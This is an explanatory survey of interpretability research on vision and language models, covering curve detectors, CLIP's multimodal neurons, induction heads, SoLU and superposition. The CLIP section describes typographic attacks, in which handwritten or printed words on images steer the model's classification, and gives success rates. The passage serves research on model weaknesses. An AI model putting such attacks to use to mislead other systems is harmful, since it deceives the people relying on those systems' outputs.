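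To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the team rotated photographs that activated one of them. As that neuron became less active, the neuron with the next orientation became more active. Neuroscientists use plots of such responses, called tuning curves, to study cells in animals' visual systems. The ten tuning curves were spread around the full circle, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill these gaps, and the extra curve detectors Gorton found in 2024 fill more of them.

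Some judgements remained subjective. In the next layer, mixed4a, neuron 406 seems to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other orientations. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles.

### How the weights make a curve detector

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over five layers. The earliest layers detect edges and lines. The third has small curve detectors, some of which respond to several nested curves at once, and the fourth, mixed3a, has larger ones. These early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, a side effect the team called an echo. The curve detectors in the fifth layer, mixed3b, have no echoes.

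The main connection is between the early curve detectors in mixed3a and the full ones in mixed3b. Leaving out the other inputs, the value before ReLU of a full detector with orientation $\theta$ at position $p$ is

$$z_\theta(p) = b_\theta + \sum_{\phi}\sum_{d} W_{\phi\to\theta}(d)\,a_\phi(p+d)$$

where $a_\phi$ is the activation of the early detector with orientation $\phi$, $b_\theta$ is the bias, and $d$ runs over a 5 by 5 grid of relative positions. A person can look at the 25 weights for each pair of orientations as a picture.

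When the two orientations match, the positive weights in the grid form a curve surrounded by weights that are near zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore activates when early detectors respond to short pieces of curve at the right places along a longer one. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. When they differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger towards the end of the curve where the early detector fits better. Olah and colleagues describe the full detector as looking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

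An example with invented numbers shows what the negative weights do. At each of three points along the curve, the matching early detector has a weight of 0.5 and the opposite one has a weight of −0.5. The bias is −1. A curve in the right orientation activates the matching detectors at 2 and produces an echo of 0.5 in the opposite ones, so the total is 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. Rotating the curve by 180 degrees changes the total to 0.75 − 3 − 1 = −3.25, which ReLU turns into 0. A straight line that activates both kinds equally leaves only the bias of −1, so the output is again 0. This would explain why the echoes disappear in mixed3b, and why Cammarata found that curves in the wrong orientation gave more negative values than straight lines did.

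The next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, as one would expect if those neurons respond to curves. This would be a strange coincidence if they responded to something else that tends to accompany curves.

The most demanding test was to write the algorithm by hand. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, without training, to create artificial curve detectors. The program used the ideas that the team had read from InceptionV1's weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compared the artificial neurons with InceptionV1's own on synthetic curves, and found that their responses approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

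This is strong evidence that the team had found a working way to detect curves, but weaker evidence that they had found everything the natural neurons do, because two mechanisms can respond alike to clean drawings and differently to cluttered photographs. The hand-written version also suggests that the many small weights the team didn't understand are unnecessary for the basic response, though they might matter for photographs or for the classifier's accuracy.

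OpenAI researchers later tried to remove this problem during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to explain.

The curve detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, a response the team called combing. Combing might help the network recognise fur or wheels, whose spokes meet the rim, or it might be a side effect of how the earlier layers suppress repeating textures. The team didn't favour any of these explanations. Combing also appears in networks that other people trained on different photographs, so it isn't an accident of one training run.

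The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. At that rate, nobody could study all of InceptionV1 in the same detail. *Curve Detectors* argues that the basics of a neuron are still usually clear within seconds on OpenAI Microscope, a public website that shows feature visualizations and strongly activating photographs for individual neurons. It says the researchers understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance. That may be true of curves, but the months of work justified their confidence in that first impression, and most neurons were never checked this way.

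### Dog heads, blurred backgrounds and rotated copies

The team also interpreted circuits for more complex features. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for recognising them. One circuit, spanning four layers, detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately. Neurons for each direction excite later neurons for the same direction and inhibit those for the other. At the end of the circuit, both groups excite neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way.

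The weights also encode where body parts should be. The neurons for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the excitatory weights extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snout ends up in the same place. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something so orderly, since the network could have learned to respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some connections bypass the left and right pathways, so this circuit is only part of the explanation.

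When the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Olah cited this as evidence that the researchers weren't fooling themselves. Almost any damage to a network can make it worse at recognising animals, but the team's explanation predicts a failure specific to one direction.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that the team did not expect, unlike curve detectors and dog-head detectors, which a person might have guessed in advance. These neurons respond when one side of their view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. They probably help the network find the edges of objects, since a camera that focuses on an object often blurs the background. Their weights follow a simple pattern. On one side, each detector has positive weights from a combination of earlier neurons that responds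 to fine detail, and on the other side, it has positive weights from a combination that responds to smooth areas. The next detector in the family has the same pattern, rotated.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show how common such copies are. InceptionV1 contains rotated copies of line detectors, copies of circle detectors at different sizes, copies of colour detectors for different hues, and mirrored pairs of dog-snout detectors. The mathematical term is equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if

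$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is a patch of an image and $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations. If the ten orientations were evenly spaced, rotating the patch by 36 degrees would shift every number in the list by one place. The weights have a matching symmetry,

$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

where $T$ rotates both neurons by the same amount, and the grid of weights rotates with them. Someone who understands the weights into one curve detector therefore understands roughly how all ten work. The symmetry is only approximate: some families have members missing, and individual neurons can have connections that their siblings lack.

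The researchers used this symmetry to make a prediction. They trained a new network on ImageNet and forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. The network had what they called "abysmal" accuracy because they made no effort to tune it, but it learned counterparts of several of InceptionV1's families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for the direction of fur. The design guaranteed rotated copies but not which features would be copied, so the prediction could have failed. People still had to judge whether the features in the two networks were alike.

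### Do other networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three other image classifiers with different designs. They had also seen some of the same early features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. All of these networks classify photographs, and all of the features are simple ones from early layers.

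Other researchers had already shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated. Olah and colleagues did not consider this conclusive, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be correlated. It would be more convincing to characterise a feature carefully, find it in many networks, and show that the same pattern of weights produces it in each.

Later papers suggest that simple features recur widely across vision models, but the evidence that circuits do is thin, since it comes from one neuron in AlexNet. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examines this neuron, which seems to detect concentric circles, and removes weights to isolate those behind its response to particular images. Its responses to arcs in different orientations depended on separate sets of weights, while its responses to arcs of different sizes in the same orientation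 shared a set, as one would expect if AlexNet, like InceptionV1, builds circle detectors from curve detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in vision transformers, which have a very different design, and plots their responses to drawn curves using a type of chart that Cammarata had introduced for InceptionV1.

But in 2020, Olah noted that some networks, such as those trained to play Atari games, seemed mostly not to learn features that a person could name, and nobody knew why. If universality holds, it may depend on what a network is trained on as well as on its design.

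### Neurons for people and ideas

In early 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a system trained to match images from the internet with their captions. CLIP has one part that processes images and another that processes text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image part and found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. Neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of one CLIP model responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". By comparison, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not much to drawings of them or to text. Neuroscientists had reported similar cells in the human brain in 2005, including one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her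 written name.

The team checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several recognisable but unrelated things, and 6% remained unexplained. The team found neurons for emotions, regions of the world, art styles and religions. Every CLIP model it examined had a neuron for Donald Trump, which also responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. Cammarata again labelled images by hand, about 650 for this neuron. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

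Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading. A neuron for East Africa activated most strongly for flags, country names and other clear signs of place, but at medium levels, which are much more common, it seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. Other neurons linked the Middle East with terrorism, and one responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI suggested that interpretability tools could help people find such associations before they use a model.

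To learn how CLIP uses these neurons, Goh and colleagues examined the weights at its final step. Ignoring where things are in the image, they approximated the score for a match between an image and a caption as

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the list of numbers that represents the caption, and $W$ is a table of weights. For a fixed caption, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives a weight for every image neuron, and these weights show which neurons support the caption. "Bored", for example, came out roughly as a neuron for relaxation plus one for grumpiness. Because the formula is an approximation, the team checked its results by artificially raising the top neuron for each emotion on a blank image. The score for the matching word went up.

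Neurons that respond to both an object and its name also make CLIP easy to fool. The finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$", so writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The researchers called this a typographic attack. It also worked with handwritten labels on real objects, so an attacker needs only a pen and paper.

To measure how often this works, they printed a short text at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and labeled the results with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's neurons. Without the text, the classifier labeled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack counted as a success if it changed the top answer to the target category.

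| Target category | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time. The neurons explain why such attacks work, but the researchers could also find attacks without them. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team knew that it was using text to classify images. The researchers found "shark" by trying the names of ImageNet categories. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text, and a search through category names would have missed "$$$".

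A list of neurons doesn't fully describe what CLIP represents. OpenAI reported that the model could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. The city also didn't seem to break down into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". The team suspected that the information was in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. OpenAI added all of the model's neurons to Microscope so that others could examine them.

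### Doubts about the approach

The most common complaint, which Olah and colleagues raised themselves, was that this research was too qualitative to be science. Machine-learning researchers tended to want a benchmark for interpretability methods, and researchers in human–computer interaction wanted studies with users. *Zoom In* proposes studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making specific claims about it that an experiment could refute. It also gives the discovery of cells as an example of a qualitative result that mattered to science. Microscopes had little scientific impact for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell.

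Hooke's example shows that qualitative work can start a science, but not that any particular reading of a neuron is right. Better evidence comes from experiments that could have contradicted those readings, such as removing the right-facing head detector or writing curve detectors by hand. Those experiments covered a small part of one network.

Another worry was that researchers might explain 95% of a network's weights and miss something dangerous in the remaining 5%. One reply at the time was that people could rebuild the part they understood and measure how much performance the network lost. A large loss would show that they had not really understood it. The hand-written curve detectors were a small version of this test, but the team could not run it on all of InceptionV1 in 2020, when they understood fewer than a third of its neurons well.

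Some readers doubted that the approach would work for very deep residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Such a network might reshape the data gradually rather than in recognisable steps, such as edges, then curves, then circles. The team had already found curve detectors in one residual network, ResNetV2-50, which was some evidence against this. A year later, Goh and colleagues added to that evidence when they found that most of the neurons they sampled in CLIP's image model, also a residual network, were interpretable. But the objection was mainly about the steps between layers, and Goh and colleagues interpreted weights at the end of CLIP without tracing how its earlier layers build a neuron for Spider-Man.

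## How was circuit analysis adapted from image models to language models?

The Clarity team had studied InceptionV1 by generating images that showed what a neuron detects and by examining the fixed weights between neurons. Neither method carried over directly when Olah and others began studying language models at Anthropic.

Feature visualization works by changing pixels in small steps. Text can't be changed this way, because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 entries, with nothing partway between "cat" and "dog". Researchers can optimize the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, but the result usually matches no real token. To study a neuron in a language model, Anthropic's researchers mostly read real text that activated it strongly. As with photographs in image models, these examples can't show which of their shared features the neuron responds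 to. If they are all football match reports, the neuron might respond to football, to the word "goal" or to sports journalism.

Attention caused a different problem. The grids of weights that Clarity had read as pictures are the same for every photograph, but an attention head recalculates for each text how much information to take from each earlier token. Elhage and colleagues show that convolution is the special case of attention where each head always takes information from the same relative position. In general the position depends on the content of the text, so researchers have to explain how a head selects tokens as well as what it does with them.

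The team started again with the simplest transformers it could train, which had no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention heads. Most had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. Attention was the new element, and studying it alone kept the mathematics simple. The team had also made little progress on MLP layers, and it called leaving them out a major weakness of the work.

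### The residual stream as a shared channel

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a later layer's input is a simple sum of the token's starting numbers and all the earlier outputs. If one layer writes to the stream through a table of weights $W_O^1$ and a later layer reads from it through $W_I^2$, then the product

$$W_I^2\,W_O^1$$

describes the direct connection between them, even if many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Clarity had read the weights between neighbouring layers of InceptionV1, and virtual weights allow the same kind of reading between any two layers.

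The individual numbers in the stream are not good units to study. In an image network, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Nothing acts on the stream's numbers separately like this. Someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs, so the 300th number, for example, has no special meaning.

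The stream is also crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. A single head uses only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can exchange information without disturbing each other. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it. The team saw hints that some heads and neurons remove information by reading it and writing back its negative. Because the stream carries so much information at once, the team preferred to trace separate connections through it rather than interpret its contents directly.

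### How a head selects tokens and what it copies

Textbooks describe a head in terms of four tables of weights, which produce queries, keys, values and outputs. Elhage and colleagues multiplied these together in pairs. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head's output there is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(x_i^T\,W_{QK}\,x_j\right)$$

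where $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The QK part compares the current token with each earlier one and gives the pair a score. Softmax turns the scores into shares $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The OV part determines what the head adds to the stream when it takes information from a token.

The two parts use separate weights, so researchers can study them separately. The shares depend on the text in a complicated way, but once researchers record them and hold them fixed, the rest of an attention-only model is linear. Anthropic still uses this method in its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence each other on one prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how attention patterns are fixed before those influences are measured.

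A transformer with no attention layers can use only the current token to predict the next one. A table $W_E$ converts the current token to a list of numbers, and a table $W_U$ converts that list to a score for each possible next token. At best, the model learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Adding one layer of heads gives

$$T = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E)$$

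In this notation, whatever stands to the left of $\otimes$ moves information between positions, and whatever stands to the right transforms the numbers at each position. $\mathrm{Id}$ on the left means that nothing moves. Multiplying out the brackets turns the product of layers into a sum of paths:

$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h\otimes\left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right)$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, and each other term is a path through one head. Every path begins and ends at tokens, so its weights can be interpreted directly. For each head, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. A similar table, $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$, shows how strongly the head attends from each current token to each earlier one.

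Together, the tables describe what the team called skip-trigrams, patterns made up of an earlier token, the current token and the next token. For example, when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text and the current token was "K", one head raised the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, which meant raising the score of an earlier token wherever it might plausibly come next.

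The tables also imply a specific kind of mistake. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK table relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV table relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither table contains the whole three-token pattern. The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights, but they did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions.

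The team could now explain how a one-layer model worked, but the model contained too much to take in at once. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a large database but can't hold it all in mind. To summarize the tables, they settled on eigenvalues, which indicate whether a table tends to map groups of tokens back to themselves. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect, since a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens instead of copying them.

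### How two heads continue a pattern

A two-layer model can use an earlier pair of words to predict the next token, whatever the words are, which no collection of skip-trigrams can do. If the text so far is "blue fox sings blue", a good guess for the next token is "fox", because "fox" followed "blue" last time. To make this guess for any pair of words, a head has to find the token that came after the earlier "blue". A head in a one-layer model can't do this, because it scores each earlier token by that token's own identity and position, and nothing about "fox" itself shows that "blue" came before it.

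The solution uses a head in each layer. The head in the first layer, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the stream of the token after it:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the current token, "blue"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | nothing | no |
| 2 | fox | "blue" came before | yes |
| 3 | sings | "fox" came before | no |
| 4 | blue | "sings" came before | no |

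The head in the second layer is the induction head. At position 4 it attends mostly to position 2, where the added information matches "blue". With invented scores of 6 for a match and 0 for anything else, softmax gives position 2 $e^6/(e^6+3)$ of the attention, or about 99%. The OV part then copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "fox". If "fox" comes next, the same procedure raises the score of "sings".

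In symbols, and leaving out other terms, the induction head's score for taking information from position $j$ is

$$t_i^T\left(W_E^T\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\,W_E\right)t_{j-1}$$

where $t_i$ is the current token, $t_{j-1}$ is the token just before position $j$, and the raised numbers mark the layer. The bracket is a table that compares two tokens, and in an induction head it gives high scores to identical or similar ones. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the first head changes the keys, which are the descriptions of earlier tokens that the second head searches.

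The team tested the explanation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The explanation also requires both the comparison table and the OV table to favor copying. Both had strongly positive eigenvalues, a sign of copying, in every induction head of the model. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong connection to the previous-token head, so using the strength of that connection as evidence would have been circular. The eigenvalue test could have failed, however, because a strong connection can have negative eigenvalues.

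The paper originally reported that this was the only significant composition in the model, because a bug in the team's software had hidden the rest. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that collects information from the last several tokens. The basic mechanism still holds, but even this small model is more complicated than the paper first suggested.

Simpler methods of explanation can also fail on induction heads. A map of the second head's attention shows that it took information from "fox", but not why. Attribution by slopes, which Olah and Satyanarayan had used on images, may miss the reason too. Raising the matching score in the example from 6 to 7 would increase the share only from 99.3% to 99.7%. The slope is almost zero, so the method assigns little importance to the earlier "blue", although the prediction depends on it.

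### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they can use the preceding text. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. For large models, the proposal covers similar tokens as well as exact repeats. When a token resembles an earlier one, the head would predict something similar to what followed the earlier token.

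Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points during training. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. The six largest ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The K-composition pattern is hard to find in the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it takes information from the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score.

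Their measure of in-context learning compares two positions in the text:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

$L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A more negative score means more in-context learning. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The score doesn't directly measure what many people mean by "in-context learning", which is the narrower ability to pick up a task such as translation from a few examples in the prompt.

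In every model with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is perhaps 1% or 2% of the way through training for a large model. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also had a visible bump there, even though it averages over so many kinds of prediction that a new skill such as arithmetic would hardly affect it. None of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

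With this change, a model reading the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both effects.

This coincidence is the first of six lines of evidence, and it could have another cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might gain a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point. Induction heads would then be one of several new mechanisms, and the others might account for much of the improvement in in-context learning. The large models, for which the claim matters most, also had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so their timing is less precise.

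To go beyond timing, the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. They let each head blend the key of each token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should now be enough for an induction head. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The one-layer result would have been hard to explain if induction heads had been a side effect of some other change that needed two layers.

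The strongest evidence comes from ablation. The team removed one head at a time from the small models and measured the change in loss, performing more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues think this damage makes ordinary prediction worse and leaves more for in-context learning to contribute, so the score is a somewhat indirect measure. Ablating a finished model also shows only that the model uses induction heads. The experiment with blended keys supports the further claim that their formation caused the sudden improvement during training.

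The team had no ablations for large models because the computation needed for a full set grows faster than the model does. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters needs about 10,000 times as much. Olsson and colleagues looked instead for heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One head that met the definition on random tokens also helped translate between English, French and German, by finding the word in the earlier sentence to translate next. Another worked on lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month followed by an animal. At the end of "January bird", it took information mostly from "April fish" rather than "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different template. On a range of such problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct places. These examples make the proposal plausible, but the researchers chose them, and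 a few heads aren't enough to establish what most in-context learning depends on.

One remaining argument is that the team could explain from the weights why induction heads in small models work, and matching on abstract features instead of exact tokens would be a natural extension of the same mechanism. The other is that the measurements looked much alike in small and large models, with no sign that a different mechanism took over at some size. However, large models have many more heads and could support mechanisms that small ones can't.

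Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence in the middle column is weaker for the second claim because in-context learning could also come from attention and MLP layers working together. If so, ablating a head would damage that joint mechanism, and the loss of performance could not be attributed to the head alone.

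### What later work confirmed or revised

Two outside researchers reported replications alongside the 2022 paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two-layer models and replaced the heads' attention with idealized versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, found heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, language models that Anthropic had not trained, that met the behavioural definition of induction heads.

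GPT-2 may use a different circuit to get the same result. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous "blue" and copies its position into the current token's stream, and that the induction head then moves one place forward. This is possible because GPT-2's stream contains information about position, unlike the streams in Anthropic's models. Clarity had claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Induction heads support this claim in that they do the same thing in many language models, but GPT-2 is a possible exception because its heads may do it differently.

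*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies how induction heads form during training, using a model simple enough to describe with 19 numbers. Three of the numbers grew large and together formed an induction head, and the loss fell as they grew. When the researchers removed the other numbers, the head formed just as fast or slightly faster, so in this model it did not depend on another mechanism forming at the same time. This resolves one of the doubts about the 2022 paper, but only for a minimal model and an artificial task.

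*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) treats the sudden appearance of these heads as established and tries to predict when it will happen. It finds no simple relation between when the heads emerge and the model's final loss, so earlier emergence does not always mean a better final model.

Barez and colleagues describe the two-layer circuit much as the original papers do. They add that the mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs, but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences. None of these results shows that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in a large model, let alone for its ability to learn a task from examples.

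### The obstacle of MLP neurons

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Many attention heads also exchange information with MLP layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their methods could explain less than a third of a normal model. Path expansion stops at an MLP layer because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, which prevents researchers from simply multiplying the weights on either side. The natural alternative was to work out what each neuron responds to, as Clarity had done. But most neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The team suspected superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons.

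Researchers still disagree about how hard these neurons are to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that transformer neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. Goodfire reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons activate in one kind of context and serve one kind of function. testingthewaters welcomes the results but asks which texts Goodfire used, since neurons that look simple on ordinary text may behave differently on new patterns, nonsense or malicious prompts.

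In 2022 Anthropic tried to make neurons more readable by changing the network itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers, GeLU, with one they called SoLU:

$$\mathrm{GeLU}(x_i) \approx x_i\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x_i), \qquad \mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

SoLU makes the neurons in a layer suppress one another, whereas with GeLU each neuron's activation depends only on its own input. Under SoLU, an input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread over many neurons loses most of it. Training should favour features that line up with single neurons.

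This change alone made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. The loss in performance disappeared when SoLU was followed by LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard spread. The resulting models ranged from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and all performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

To test readability, the researchers took 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes. The evaluators, who had also helped write the paper, saw about 20 passages for each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single idea explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the share rose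 only from 33% to 42%, or from about 20 neurons to 25 out of 60, a difference that could easily be chance.

The team didn't know whether the largest model represented ideas too sophisticated for anyone to recognise in two minutes or SoLU worked less well in deep networks. It also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and the result fell about halfway between the other two. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the LayerNorm, which the team had added only to restore performance.

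The SoLU models gave the team its first general view of MLP layers. Many early neurons joined pieces of words into meaningful units, such as "Trend" and "ing" into "Trending", or distinguished the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract properties, and one responded to numbers only when they counted people. Late neurons turned words back into tokens, for example by raising the score of "rag" after "st" to spell "stragglers". A one-layer model allowed a stronger check on what a neuron does, because the neuron's weights directly affect the predictions. One neuron responded to base64, a way of encoding data as random-looking letters and digits, and its weights raised the scores of tokens that look like base64 and lowered those of common English words.

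LayerNorm may also have let the network keep some features spread over many neurons despite SoLU. SoLU shrinks such features, but if every activation in the layer is small, LayerNorm enlarges them all again before the next step. *Softmax Linear Units* presents evidence that some features survived this way. They were harder to find than before, because the evaluators looked at activations before the rescaling, where these features were faint. The performance penalty without LayerNorm fits this explanation, since suppressing superposition should worsen the performance of a network that relies on it.

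The team later lost confidence in its measure of readability as well. The evaluators saw only the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, but a neuron can respond to one thing when very active and to several others when less active. SoLU makes this problem worse because it is designed to make large activations cleaner. In later work, Anthropic's researchers examined the full range of activations and stopped relying on a change in architecture to separate features.

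## Why did Anthropic replace neurons with learned features?

Most neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret even though they were easy to list. Anthropic had tried to fix this by changing the network, using an activation function called SoLU, but that only partly worked. If superposition was the cause, the features were still present in the activations as directions that didn't line up with neurons, and researchers needed a way to find them.

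Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first asked whether a network could store features this way. They trace the idea to Arora and colleagues, who had suggested that the list of numbers representing a word with several meanings might be the sum of separate lists, one for each meaning. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions that are exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. So a network could give each feature its own direction, with a little overlap between them. The overlap does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two overlapping features will seldom be active at once.

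### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it to $m$ numbers, and tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the table $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. The data are synthetic, so the researchers know exactly what the features are. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how much an error in that feature counts towards the loss:

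$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

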